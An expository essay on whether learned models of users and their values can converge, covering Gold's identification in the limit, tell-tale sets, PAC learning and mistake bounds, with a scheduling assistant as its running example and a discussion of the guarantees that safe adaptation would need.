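# Whether learned models of users and human values converge, and what guarantees safe adaptation needs

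## What it means for a model of a person to converge

A user model is a computer system's learned description of how a particular person is likely to behave, such as what she will say or which suggestions she will accept. Recommender systems, tutoring programs and conversational assistants all keep one in some form. The system observes the person's choices, corrections or ratings, updates the model, and changes its own behaviour to fit. Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022), in *Differentiable User Models*, divide user modelling into two steps. The system first infers information specific to the user from her observed behaviour, then uses it to predict what she will do.

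The accuracy of a system's model of a person matters more when the system acts for that person as well as advising them. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an advanced AI assistant as an agent with a natural language interface that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. They warn that greater autonomy brings more potential for accidents from misinterpreted instructions. A film recommendation based on a wrong model of the user can waste her evening, but an assistant that answers her mail using the same model can do much more damage before anyone corrects it.

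Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, contains many theorems showing that a model will approach the truth given enough data. It also contains many proofs that, in other settings, no learner can do so. Which kind of result applies to a model of a person depends on details that the phrase "the model converges" leaves out.

### What a person will do and what she wants

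A user model predicts behaviour. A value model is a learned account of what a person wants or judges good, usually expressed as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. If an employee always accepts her director's request for a call at seven in the evening because she sees no way to refuse, a user model that predicts she will accept is correct, but a value model that scores the call highly on the same evidence is wrong. In some settings the reward function is unidentifiable, meaning no amount of the available kind of data can determine it.

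The reward model is the closest thing to an explicit value model in current practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which a reward model learns from a user's feedback to score behaviour, and an agent learns by trial and error to earn high scores. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The feedback can include demonstrations, numerical scores or preferences between two stretches of behaviour. The scheme depends on the explicit assumption that a system can learn user intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", and Leike and colleagues add that nothing guarantees success. They consider only one agent and one user. Developers of large assistants generally train a reward model on the judgements of many people, so its scores describe a composite rater who may not closely resemble any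 actual user.

AI assistants store most of their information about a user in profiles, which the companies call memory. In April 2024, ChatGPT began keeping a list of saved memories, adding entries in response to strong cues such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also reviewed past conversations and written its own description of the user, and in June 2026 the company began releasing a more capable version, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Claude saves separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*. Google's Gemini shows users a summary of their background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, according to a reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*.

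These profiles mix the two kinds of model. OpenAI uses "preference" to cover an instruction about what to leave out of future replies, a constraint such as vegetarianism, and the inference that somebody who lives near San Francisco will want local suggestions. The first two are close to statements of what the user wants, while the last is a prediction about what she will find relevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) deliberately combines the profile and the value model. Its reward model takes the stored memory as an input and learns, from users' own preferences between responses, whether and how memory should shape an answer.

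An assistant also adapts within a single conversation. After a user complains about long answers, a language model tends to give shorter ones, with no change to its parameters or to any profile. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) classes this recent context as short-term memory, which is limited by the model's context window. It contrasts this with long-term memory, which accumulates across sessions and is more vulnerable to overload and stale content. Within the conversation, the user model exists only in how the output depends on the text so far.

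### Four things to fix

Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, list what a formal model of learning has to specify: the possible targets, the learners under consideration, the information they receive, the hypothesis space from which they draw their conjectures, and the criterion of success. The same list applies to models of people, but we can omit the learners, because a positive theorem supplies a learner that succeeds and a negative theorem rules out every learner of the relevant kind. That leaves the targets, the information, the hypothesis space and the criterion of success.

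The example here is a scheduling assistant that learns which meeting requests its user would accept, so that it can eventually reply for her. It learns by observing what she does with the requests, each of which has a sender, a proposed time, a length and a line about the purpose.

The learner's target might be the set of requests the user would accept, which belongs to a user model, or the set of meetings worth her time, which belongs to a value model. The target can change over time. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for dinner suggestions in Singapore, flies home, and still gets Singapore restaurants when she next wants a takeaway, because a profile that was accurate during the trip is now out of date. The learning itself can also change the target, since the user may refuse more firmly once she notices that the assistant learns from refusals.

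The hypothesis class is the set of candidate models the learner can choose from. A class is realizable if it contains the true model and misspecified if it does not. Suppose the assistant's class holds only rules about the day and the hour, but the user decides mainly by who is asking. Every rule in the class is wrong, and more data can at best lead the assistant to the least bad one. Lange and colleagues exclude this case by definition, since they require the hypothesis space to include a correct description of every possible target. That assumption is hard to defend for models of people. Hämäläinen and colleagues, whose experiments include a cognitive model of how people search a drop-down menu, call misspecification "very likely in user models". They retrain on a mixture of simulated and observed behaviour, which can narrow the mismatch but does not guarantee that the class contains the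 true model of the user.

The data a model learns from can differ in kind and in order. Positive data contain only examples of what the person accepts, while labelled data contain examples of what she accepts and what she refuses, each marked as such. An assistant that reads only the user's calendar has positive data, because the calendar lists the meetings she agreed to but not the ones she declined. If it also reads her replies to invitations, it has labelled data.

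The examples a model learns from can arrive in random or adversarial order. Angluin's 1988 paper on learning by asking questions includes both in the usual assumption, an "arbitrarily or stochastically generated" sequence of classified examples, but the difference between them is large. In random order, each example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Adversarial order allows any sequence, so a guarantee has to hold for the worst one. For example, a user might accept a meeting exactly when it starts after some time of day that the assistant does not know. With random requests, the gap between the latest refused time and the earliest accepted time soon narrows, and few new requests fall inside it. An adversarial sequence can place every request inside the gap, and if start times can be arbitrarily close together, the assistant may keep making errors for as long as it runs.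 Even without an adversary, a guarantee that assumed random draws from the old mix of senders no longer applies once a company reorganisation brings a wave of unfamiliar ones.

The earliest standard of success is identification in the limit, which requires the learner to reach a correct guess after some finite time and never change it. The learner need not know that this has happened, and Lange and colleagues point out that in general no procedure can decide whether it has. Other standards require a small probability of error after a stated number of examples, or cap the total number of errors.

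Bayesian learners call for a different standard again, because they spread probability over the candidates where other learners commit to one guess. The prior is the probability of each candidate before any data, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. If θ stands for a candidate model of the user, then

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ),

where the last factor is the prior and the middle one measures how well θ predicted what the user did. Say that the class holds two candidates, a user who accepts nine in ten afternoon requests and a user who accepts two in ten, each with a prior of one half. One accepted afternoon request raises the posterior of the first candidate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Convergence may then mean that the posterior piles up on the true candidate, or merely that the assistant's predictions become accurate, which is a weaker result.

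Product evaluations use none of these standards. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own figures, in which adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8%. These figures compare successive products on a test. They are evidence of better engineering, but they do not show whether either product, given enough time with one user, would settle on a correct model of her. The gap between recall and adherence also matters, because a system can retrieve a preference and then fail to follow it. A claim about the stored model is therefore different from a claim about behaviour. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations of personalization and finds none that tests whether a system both remembers and acts on the same preference.

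### One claim, true and false

One example of a convergence claim is that, after finitely many requests, the assistant's guess at the full set of requests the user would accept is correct and never changes again. The target is that set, and the standard is identification in the limit. The hypothesis class consists of a user who accepts every request and all users who accept only the requests on some finite list, of any length. There are infinitely many possible requests because the line about the purpose can contain any text.

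The claim is true for labelled data in which every possible request eventually appears, in any order. The assistant guesses "everything" until it sees a refusal, and from then on it guesses exactly the requests that she has accepted so far. If she does accept everything, the guess is right from the start. If she accepts only a finite list, she must eventually refuse a request, and once that has happened and every item on the list has appeared, the guess stays right.

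Suppose the assistant sees only the calendar, which never shows the refusal its strategy depends on. If it keeps guessing that the user accepts only what it has seen, it will always be wrong about a user who accepts everything. If it switches at some point to guessing "everything", and the user's list contains only what it has seen so far, no later entry will contradict the guess. No other strategy avoids this problem. E. Mark Gold, who founded this line of research in 1967, proved that no learner can identify from positive data a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, where a language is a set of strings. According to his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, labelled data suffice for the context-sensitive languages, a very broad class, but positive data do not suffice even for the regular languages, which a machine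 with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

The true version also becomes false under a different standard. Suppose the user's colleagues want a cap on the number of errors the assistant makes, fixed before it starts. After the first refusal, the assistant predicts "refuse" for every request it has not yet seen her accept, so it makes one more error for each new item on her list. The list can be any length, so no cap fixed in advance can be guaranteed. At twenty requests a working day, a list of ten thousand items would take at least two years to appear in full.

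Gold's theorem is about sets of strings, and applying it to the user is an interpretation. That interpretation assumes that she has a fixed answer to every conceivable request, that the record contains no errors, and that everything she would accept eventually comes up. No real user meets these conditions. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the sets of requests real people would accept form a class as rich as the one in the example.

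### Safe adaptation

Even where the claim is true, the assistant's owner cannot use it to decide when to let the assistant reply unsupervised. Identification in the limit sets no deadline for convergence and provides no way to detect when it has happened. An assistant with that guarantee might, in its first month, decline the only slot a hospital has offered the user for an operation, and perfect accuracy from the third year onwards would not recover the slot.

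Safe adaptation means changing behaviour based on a learned model of a person while keeping the risk of serious harm bounded, both during learning and after it. Setting that bound requires a number and a list of what counts as serious harm. For example, one might require at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the assistant, from the day it is installed, ever declines a medical appointment the user would have kept. Declining an occasional coffee with a colleague would not count towards that limit.

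The concern behind the definition is an old one in research on autonomous systems. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways such systems can give users grounds for trust, holds that a system must learn a user's utility (a measure of how good outcomes are for her) safely if some actions have irreversibly bad consequences. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) gives an everyday example. A robot learning one person's values from her feedback does something slightly harmful, such as stealing candy, and receives a penalty. It should then avoid similar acts it has never tried, without needing hundreds or thousands of rounds of feedback, which she may be unwilling or unable to give. Both requirements concern how the system behaves while it is still learning, which a theorem about the limit does not cover.

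Safety can require less knowledge than good service does, which may help. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) argues that learning safe policies is fundamentally different from learning optimal ones, and that a learner can do it separately and more efficiently. The learner receives a yes-or-no damage signal when it violates a constraint, and with probability one it identifies all the unsafe actions in finite expected time. With this approach, a scheduling assistant could learn what it must never do long before it learned everything its user likes. But the learner discovers damage by incurring some of it, and the theorem only limits that exposure, so the guarantee is adequate for missed coffees but not for the operation.

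Current assistants leave much of the checking to the user. People can view what Claude remembers by topic and edit or delete any of it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. ChatGPT users can correct a summary of its memory, but OpenAI cautions in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the summary may not include every detail the system can draw on. This kind of review catches the errors that users happen to notice, often because the assistant has already acted on them.

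The question is which convergence claims would justify acting on a model of a person, and when. A claim would justify letting the scheduling assistant reply by itself on a given Monday only if the user plausibly satisfies the claim's assumptions and its guarantee covers the replies sent that Monday.

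## Identification in the limit, and why rich hypothesis classes defeat it

Gold wanted to define precisely what it means to be able to speak a language, and Lange and colleagues report that he was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak one. His 1967 paper, *Language identification in the limit*, treats learning as a process with no final step. An assistant that reads its user's calendar faces the same task, with meeting requests in place of strings and the set of requests she accepts in place of the language.

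### The rules of the game

A teacher and a learner both know a class of candidate languages. The teacher secretly picks a target from this class and shows the learner strings from it one at a time. The teacher chooses the order and may repeat strings, but every string in the target must eventually appear. Such a sequence is called a text for the target. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the target and gets no feedback on whether it is right.

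The learner succeeds on a text if its guesses eventually settle on the target and never change again. A learner identifies the class if it succeeds on every text for every candidate. If there were only one known target, the learner could trivially succeed by guessing it every time.

*Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) gives an example of the game with sets of whole numbers. The teacher shows 6, and the learner guesses the set that contains only 6. After 18, the learner switches to the multiples of six, and it keeps that guess after 60. The teacher then shows 14, which is not a multiple of six, so the learner switches to the even numbers and keeps that guess after 1002.

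If the five examples come from the set of even numbers, the learner has converged. If they come from the set of all whole numbers, an odd number will eventually appear and show that the guess is wrong. If they come from a set containing only those five numbers, the guess is too large, and no later example will contradict it. Shafer calls this error over-generalization, and the negative results for positive data all depend on it.

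### Why no learner succeeds

Gold proved that no learner can identify from positive data a class containing every finite set and at least one infinite set. Shafer's short proof, which simplifies Gold's with an idea from Lenore and Manuel Blum, has two steps.

Suppose a learner identifies the class, and let L be an infinite set in it. The first step is to show that some finite sequence of strings from L locks the learner, meaning that no further strings from L, in any number or order, will change its guess. If no such sequence existed, every finite sequence from L could be extended with strings from L that change the learner's guess. We could then build a text by writing down the first string of L, adding strings that change the guess, writing down the second string of L, and so on. This text would contain every string of L, yet the learner would change its guess infinitely often, contradicting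 the assumption that it identifies L. So a locking sequence exists. The locked guess must be L, because the sequence can be extended to a full text for L, on which the learner has to end up correct.

Let F be the set of strings in the locking sequence. F is finite, so it belongs to the class. Suppose the learner sees the locking sequence and then its first string repeated forever. This is a text for F, since it contains every string in F and no others. But all of these strings also belong to L, so the learner keeps guessing L and never identifies F.

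Neither step depends on how the learner arrives at its guesses. Shafer states the theorem for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but the argument applies to any rule that assigns a guess to each finite sequence of examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) likewise point out in *Language Generation in the Limit* that more computing power would not help, because identification is impossible even for a learner defined only as a mathematical function, regardless of how much computation it takes to evaluate.

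### The adversary's moves against a scheduling assistant

A much smaller class is enough to defeat the scheduling assistant. The possible requests can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, from least to most demanding. The user accepts either exactly the requests from 1 to n, for some n, or all of them. The assistant sees only the requests she accepts.

An adversary can beat any assistant by choosing which accepted requests to show it. The adversary repeats request 1 until the assistant guesses that the user accepts only request 1, then repeats request 2 until the assistant guesses that the limit is 2, and continues in the same way with request 3 and beyond. If the assistant never makes the expected guess at some stage, it fails on a user with that limit, who could have produced exactly this record. If it passes every stage, it fails on the user who accepts everything. That user could have produced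 the full record, since it includes every request, but the assistant has guessed a finite limit infinitely often and so never settled on "everything".

Suppose, for example, that the assistant guesses "everything" if the user has accepted a previously unseen request within the past month, and otherwise guesses that the limit is the highest number seen so far. This rule is eventually right about every user with a limit. But if the user accepts everything, the adversary follows each new request with more than a month of repeats, and the assistant goes back to guessing a finite limit each time. Lengthening the month to a year doesn't help, because the adversary can extend the repeats to more than a year.

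The adversary is a proof device and need not correspond to anyone who wishes the user harm. Once the assistant's rule is fixed, one could work out in advance the whole record that makes it fail. The theorem requires only that events could occur in that order.

### Tell-tale sets

In 1980, Dana Angluin characterized exactly which classes of languages can be identified in the limit from positive examples, using the idea of a tell-tale set. A tell-tale set for a language L is a finite set of strings from L such that no proper subset of L in the class contains them all. Once those strings have appeared, a learner can safely guess L, because no proper subset of L in the class still fits the evidence.

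Angluin's theorem concerns classes of languages that a program can list, with a test for whether any given string belongs to any given language. A computable learner can identify such a class from positive data if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale set and a program can list the strings in each language's tell-tale set. The program doesn't have to signal when a list is complete.

Tell-tales are necessary because, if a learner identifies L, the strings in a locking sequence for L form a tell-tale set. Otherwise some candidate that is a proper subset of L would contain all those strings. If a text for that candidate began with the locking sequence, the learner would keep guessing L and never identify the candidate.

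Tell-tales are also sufficient. The learner names the first candidate in the list that contains every string seen so far and whose tell-tale strings, as far as the program has listed them, have all appeared. Every wrong candidate before the target is eventually ruled out. If the candidate's full tell-tale set lies inside the target, the target cannot be a proper subset of the candidate, so the target contains a string that the candidate lacks, and that string eventually appears. If part of the tell-tale set lies outside the target, the learner drops the candidate once the program lists a tell-tale string that is not in the target. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches the target and stays there.

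For example, the class of users who each accept every request except one passes. No user's set of accepted requests is a proper subset of another's, so any single accepted request serves as a tell-tale. The assistant guesses that the user refuses the lowest-numbered request it has not yet seen accepted. If the user refuses only request 40, the guess becomes correct once requests 1 to 39 have all appeared, and it never changes after that.

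The class fails if it gains one more candidate, the user who accepts everything. For any finite set of requests proposed as her tell-tale, some request lies outside the set. The user who refuses only that request accepts the whole set but not everything, so the set can't be a tell-tale for the new candidate. The class of users with limits fails for the same reason. The request at a user's limit is a tell-tale for her, but the class also includes a user with no limit, who has no tell-tale.

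Whether a class is too rich therefore depends on how its members nest inside one another, and its size is a poor guide. Lange and colleagues describe a case where a small change in definition can make a class unidentifiable. A pattern is a string with blanks, such as "review of x with y", and its language consists of every string that results from filling the blanks. If each blank must receive some text, a filled pattern is at least as long as the pattern itself, so any one string fits only finitely many patterns, which is enough to make the class identifiable. If blanks may stay empty, a string can fit infinitely many patterns. Whether this larger class is identifiable was an open question for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not for alphabets of certain sizes. A designer whose assistant learned templates of acceptable requests could allow empty blanks without noticing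 that this might make the class unidentifiable.

Even where a class passes, the learner may have to overshoot before it converges, guessing that the user accepts more than she does. A cautious designer might want an assistant that never does this. A learner that changes its guess only when an example contradicts it will never overshoot if it identifies the class, because it could not recover from an overshoot. But Lange and Zeugmann proved that some classes can be identified by a program, though not by one that changes its guess only when contradicted, and the survey concludes that over-general guesses are unavoidable in general. For such classes, an assistant that acted on each guess could accept meetings the user would have refused, even though it was certain to learn her rule in the end.

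### What refusals add

Gold also considered labelled data in which every possible string eventually appears. With this kind of data, a method called identification by enumeration works for any class of sets that a program can list, provided that a single program can decide whether any given string belongs to any given set in the class. The learner keeps the candidates in a fixed order and always names the first one that agrees with every label so far.

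In the proof, each wrong candidate ahead of the target disagrees with it about at least one string, and the label for that string eventually arrives and eliminates the candidate. Only finitely many candidates are ahead of the target, so the learner eventually names a correct one, and no later label can eliminate it. If the scheduling assistant starts with "everything" and then tries the limits 1, 2, 3 and so on, a refusal of request 8 eliminates "everything" and every limit of 8 or more. An acceptance of request 7 then leaves only the limit of 7.

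On positive data, the same method can stop before it reaches the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a learner that works down the list and moves on only when an example contradicts the current candidate. If a larger set that contains the target comes earlier in the list, no example will contradict it, so the learner never moves on.

Labels remove this danger, as Shafer shows in terms of tell-tales in a remark about learning functions. Each labelled example is a pair, a request and an answer. Two different users answer at least one request differently, so neither user's complete set of pairs can contain the other's. Over-generalization therefore cannot occur, and any single pair serves as a tell-tale.

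Real records fall between positive and labelled data, because the assistant sees a refusal only if somebody sent the request and the user answered it. In the class of users with limits, an incomplete record of refusals is enough, as long as at least one refusal eventually appears for every user who has a limit. The assistant guesses "everything" until it sees a refusal, and afterwards takes the highest accepted number as the user's limit.

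Identification is harder for other classes. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that sees examples from a target language K and a harmful language H, each labelled with its source, and has to identify the part of K that lies outside H. An example from K may later appear as an example from H, so the learner can never conclude from the first label that it is safe. The scheduling assistant would face roughly the same problem if the user could later cancel any meeting she had accepted.

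In their counterexample, K contains all the integers, and H at first appears to contain only zero and the positive even numbers. Whenever the learner names the safe set that fits the evidence so far, the adversary reveals one more negative number as harmful, first −1, then −2, and so on. If the learner never names the fitting set at some stage, it is wrong, because the adversary can leave H as it stands. If it does name it at every stage, it is wrong infinitely often, because H turns out to contain every negative number. Anastasopoulos and colleagues infer that a subset of the negative examples gives the learner no additional power, but their theorem shows only that some classes stay unidentifiable with partial negatives. In the class of users with limits, a single refusal is enough to make identification possible.

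### The user who always does the opposite

Complete labels still leave a second barrier, which concerns what a program can compute. Suppose that requests arrive in a fixed order and that a predictor forecasts each of the user's answers from her earlier ones. The predictor can be any program that always returns a forecast. Write 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and let P(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) be its forecast for request t. Now define a user by the rule

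aₜ = 1 − P(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

Suppose a program P predicts which of two actions a user will take next, and she always takes the other one. P is wrong every time, yet her behaviour is computable, because anyone can reproduce it by running P and reversing the result. The same argument applies to every such program, so no computable predictor can correctly predict all computable behaviour.

The user in this argument need not know that the predictor exists, and her behaviour may be very simple. Suppose a predictor forecasts whichever answer has been more common so far, and forecasts acceptance when the two are tied. A user who alternates between refusing and accepting requests, starting with a refusal, defeats this predictor every time. The counts are tied before the first request, so it forecasts acceptance and she refuses. Refusals are then more common, so it forecasts a refusal and she accepts.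 The counts are now tied again, and the cycle repeats.

No computable learner can identify every computable pattern of answers, even if it only names a rule for the user's behaviour and does not forecast her next answer. Suppose one could. After any finite record, the user might go on to accept everything or to refuse everything. Both continuations are computable and they differ, so the learner must eventually name a different rule for each, and at least one of them must make it change its current guess. A program can extend the record along whichever continuation produces a change first, then repeat the procedure from the new record forever, so the resulting behaviour is computable. The learner changes its guess infinitely often on that behaviour and so never identifies it, which contradicts the assumption.

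This is consistent with the success of enumeration, because no program can produce a list of exactly the decidable sets with a working membership test for each. If one could, consider a user who accepts request n exactly when the nth set on the list leaves it out. Her rule would be computable, yet it would differ from every set on the list. The list does exist as a mathematical object, and a learner that could consult it would identify every decidable set from labelled data. For a similar reason, the argument does not apply to Ray Solomonoff's idealised Bayesian predictor, which no program can compute.

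Learning can therefore fail because the data contain too little information to identify the target, as in Gold's theorem, or because the learner cannot compute the answer, as with the contrarian user. Lange and colleagues draw the same distinction. The second kind of failure can also occur on positive data, if every language in the class has a tell-tale set but no program can list those sets.

| Data and class | Computable learner | Learner with no computational limits |
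|---|---|---|
| Positive data, every finite set and one infinite set | Fails | Fails |
| Positive data, tell-tales exist but no program can list them | Fails | Succeeds |
| Labelled data, any listed class of decidable sets | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Labelled data, all decidable sets | Fails | Succeeds |

*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks learning problems by the quality of their feedback and separates what is computable from what is learnable. It places formal language learning at a level where evidence eventually refutes every wrong hypothesis but never confirms the right one. That description fits labelled data but overstates what positive examples alone can do, since they never refute a guess that contains the whole target language and more.

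For models of people, the computational barrier is probably the less serious one. If a designer fixes in advance how many steps a rule may take to decide each request, a program can list all the rules that stay within that limit, and enumeration can identify any of them from labelled data. It seems reasonable to assume that human users' rules obey some such limit. But no assumption about computing power would help an assistant that sees only acceptances.

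### Objections from how people behave

A proof that relies on an adversarial order of examples may seem irrelevant to people, since they do not schedule their meetings to mislead software. Angluin studied randomly drawn examples in a separate 1988 paper. How much random order helps depends on what the learner can assume about the probabilities.

Drawing requests at random does not make the class of users with limits learnable if the assistant may assume nothing about the requests' probabilities. Suppose that an assistant succeeds with probability one on independent draws from any fixed distribution that gives every accepted request some chance of appearing. For a user whose limit is 1, the assistant names that limit after some number of draws with probability at least three quarters. We can then add further requests that are so rare that they probably won't appear within that many draws,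 and the assistant will still name the limit 1 at that point with probability at least one half. Next, we can give request 2 most of the remaining probability, wait until the assistant would very likely name the limit 2, and make everything beyond request 2 rarer still. Continuing in this way produces one fixed distribution in which every request can appear and, for each n, the assistant names the limit n at some point with probability at least one half. So when the user accepts everything, the assistant names a finite limit infinitely often with probability at least one half, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeds with probability one.

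Random order does help if the assistant knows something about the frequencies. Suppose it knows that, for a user who accepts everything, one in a hundred accepted requests would have a number above 50. The chance that a thousand accepted requests from such a user would all be numbered 50 or below is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the assistant sees a thousand like this, the absence of higher numbers is evidence that the user has a limit.

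Shafer makes the same point with an example of two people at lunch. Bob always orders pasta or soup, and Alice concludes that he is unlikely to order the salad. Gold's framework doesn't support this reasoning, because it treats a single order of each dish and a million orders of each as the same evidence. Shafer uses the example to motivate a probabilistic definition of learning. But the reasoning works only for things that would have come up often. If six weeks of records contain no invitation to a hospital appointment, the scheduling assistant can infer almost nothing about whether its user would accept one.

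The proofs also need infinitely many possible requests, whereas a person answers only finitely many in her life. If each user accepts only a finite set, the assistant can identify her by guessing exactly the requests it has seen her accept. This satisfies the definition, but the assistant never predicts that she will accept a request it hasn't already seen her accept. Its guess becomes correct only once every acceptable request has appeared.

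A finite hypothesis class is more useful, and every finite class is identifiable from positive data. Even so, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that no fixed number of positive examples is guaranteed to be enough. Their two candidates are the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the target might still be either one. The same is true of labelled examples, because the one that separates two candidates may come arbitrarily late. For a finite class, labelled data do allow a bound on the learner's total mistakes, but not on when the last mistake will occur. A person's finite memory does not make the class finite. Each regular language can be recognised with a fixed, finite memory, yet the class of all regular languages includes every finite set and many infinite ones, so Gold's theorem applies to it. To make the class finite,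 the designer would have to put a known cap on the size of the memory.

The last objection is that the assistant could ask the user. Lange and colleagues survey a model of learning by queries, due to Angluin, in which a teacher answers truthfully and the learner must stop after finitely many questions with a correct answer. Any class that a learner can identify by asking "Is this string in the language?" is also identifiable from positive data alone. The reverse is false, since the class of all finite sets is identifiable from positive data but not by such questions. In the scheduling example, these questions can identify a user who has a limit, because a yes to one request and a no to the next one up reveal it. But if the user accepts everything, the assistant can never safely stop asking, because even after a yes to request 1,000,000 it cannot rule out a higher limit.

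The result changes if the assistant is not required to stop. An assistant that asks about every request in turn collects labelled data, and enumeration will then identify any listed class in the limit. It still can't detect when it has finished, and the user has to answer questions indefinitely. The contrarian argument also still applies, because it already assumed that the assistant would learn every answer.

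A question about the whole rule can be far more informative. "Do you accept every request?" would settle the hard part of the scheduling example if the user could answer it reliably. But Gold studied learning from examples because speakers cannot, in general, state the rules of the language they speak. Similarly, a user may be able to say whether she would take a particular call at seven in the evening and still be wrong about whether she would take every such call. Lange and colleagues add that no program could compute the answers to some questions in the query model.

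### From languages to people

In the best-known attempt to apply Gold's theorem to people, the learner is a child acquiring language, in the role the assistant has here. Johnson (2004) sets out the argument. Children hear few corrections, so something other than negative evidence must stop them from settling on a language that is too large. Proponents conclude that it is an innate ability specific to language. Johnson notes that views differ on what the theorem shows.

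Shafer offers a different explanation for at least part of the children's success. A child who says "goed" may eventually stop because "go" and "walked" are both common in the speech around her while "goed" is not. On that account, children have evidence that Gold's framework leaves out, so the theorem doesn't describe their situation. The same could be true of a system that models its user. If such a system learned reliably from acceptances alone, we could infer that the real class of users was narrower than Gold's, or that the system was using frequencies or other assumptions.

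Recent work applies the framework to language models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan relax the task from identifying a language to generating new strings from it, and Anastasopoulos and colleagues use the framework to study safe output. None of the works discussed here states Gold's theorem as a result about a system's model of its user. Shafer's lunch example comes closest, but Shafer calls it silly and uses it to show what the framework leaves out. Applying the theorem to user models is therefore an interpretation that needs its own justification.

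Some of the idealisations in that interpretation do not weaken the negative result. Real users change their minds and real calendars contain mistakes, but neither makes identification from acceptances any easier. The requirement that identification be exact matters more. Gold's theorem shows that every learner fails on some candidate in the class. It gives no reason to think that a particular scheduling assistant's user is that candidate, and it does not measure how wrong the assistant would be about her. An assistant that wrongly concludes that its user accepts everything might be mistaken about one request in a million or about most of her week, and both are the same failure under identification in the limit.

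## Kinds of learning guarantee, and which can be used before learning is over

Identification in the limit does not restrict what a learner does before it settles on the right answer. Some other standards of success in learning theory limit the errors a learner makes while it is still learning.

The standards are easy to compare when the class of users with limits is finite. In this version, there are only 1,023 possible requests, still numbered from least to most demanding, and the user's limit is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The scheduling assistant therefore has 1,024 candidate profiles, one of which is correct. After each request, it finds out whether she accepted.

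### Announcing the answer

Under finite identification, the learner observes examples for as long as it needs, then names one candidate and stops. Its answer must be correct, so it must wait until the examples rule out every other candidate. With labelled data, the assistant can do this. Once the user has accepted request 300 and refused request 301, only a limit of 300 fits, and the assistant can name it.

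This condition is much stricter than Angluin's condition for identification in the limit. If the assistant sees only acceptances, it can still identify the user in the limit by guessing the highest number accepted so far. But it can never announce a limit of 300, because a user with a limit of 301 could have produced the same record.

Finite identification is attractive for cautious designs because an assistant that leaves every reply to the user until the announcement does no harm in the meantime. But the standard sets no deadline, and request 301 might not arrive for ten years. The announcement is also reliable only if the class is realizable. If the user decides by who is asking, the assistant may eliminate 1,023 profiles and announce the last one, with no sign that it is wrong.

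### Accurate enough, with high probability

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allows the learned model some error but fixes in advance how many examples the learner gets. The learner sees examples drawn at random from a distribution it does not know. The designer chooses a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable chance of failure δ. After the fixed number of examples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a model that is wrong about at most a fraction ε of new examples from that distribution.

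For a finite class H, the learner can pick any candidate that fits all the examples. A candidate whose error rate exceeds ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,024 profiles, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the assistant needs 993 requests, or about ten weeks at twenty a working day.

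The guarantee doesn't cover those ten weeks. Afterwards, it limits only the average error over the usual distribution of requests. If one request in two hundred is a medical appointment, a profile that gets every medical appointment wrong can still meet the 1% target. The guarantee also holds only while that distribution stays the same, and it may change once the assistant starts replying and colleagues adjust what they send.

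*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) applies the same standard to value models. In its setting, a reward function marks each response to a prompt as good or bad. The learner is given sets of responses with the good ones marked, and must then pick a good response from a new set. If each response has at least a one in five chance of being good, 24 responses are enough to include a good one 99% of the time.

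Hanneke and colleagues prove that this task is learnable exactly when the class of reward functions has a finite "alignment dimension", which is the largest number of response pairs the class can shatter. The two responses in each pair answer the same prompt. The class shatters a set of pairs if, for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some reward function in the class marks the chosen responses good and the others bad. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is in the class, and its guarantee applies only after training.

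### Capping the number of mistakes

A mistake bound applies from the first request. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a learner that predicts the answer to each example and then finds out whether it was right. The bound caps the total number of wrong predictions over any sequence of examples, including one that an adversary has chosen.

The halving algorithm achieves such a bound for any finite class. It keeps a list of the candidates that agree with every answer so far and predicts what most of them predict. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the candidates on the list were also wrong, and it removes them. The true candidate is never removed, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, which is ten for 1,024 profiles.

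For users with limits, an adversary can force all ten mistakes. It starts with request 512, which exactly half of the profiles accept, and chooses the answer the assistant didn't predict. It then splits the remaining 512 profiles in the same way, and continues until one is left. Other classes of the same size are easier. If each of 1,024 users accepts a different request out of 1,024 and refuses the rest, the algorithm predicts refusals until the acceptance appears, so it makes at most one mistake.

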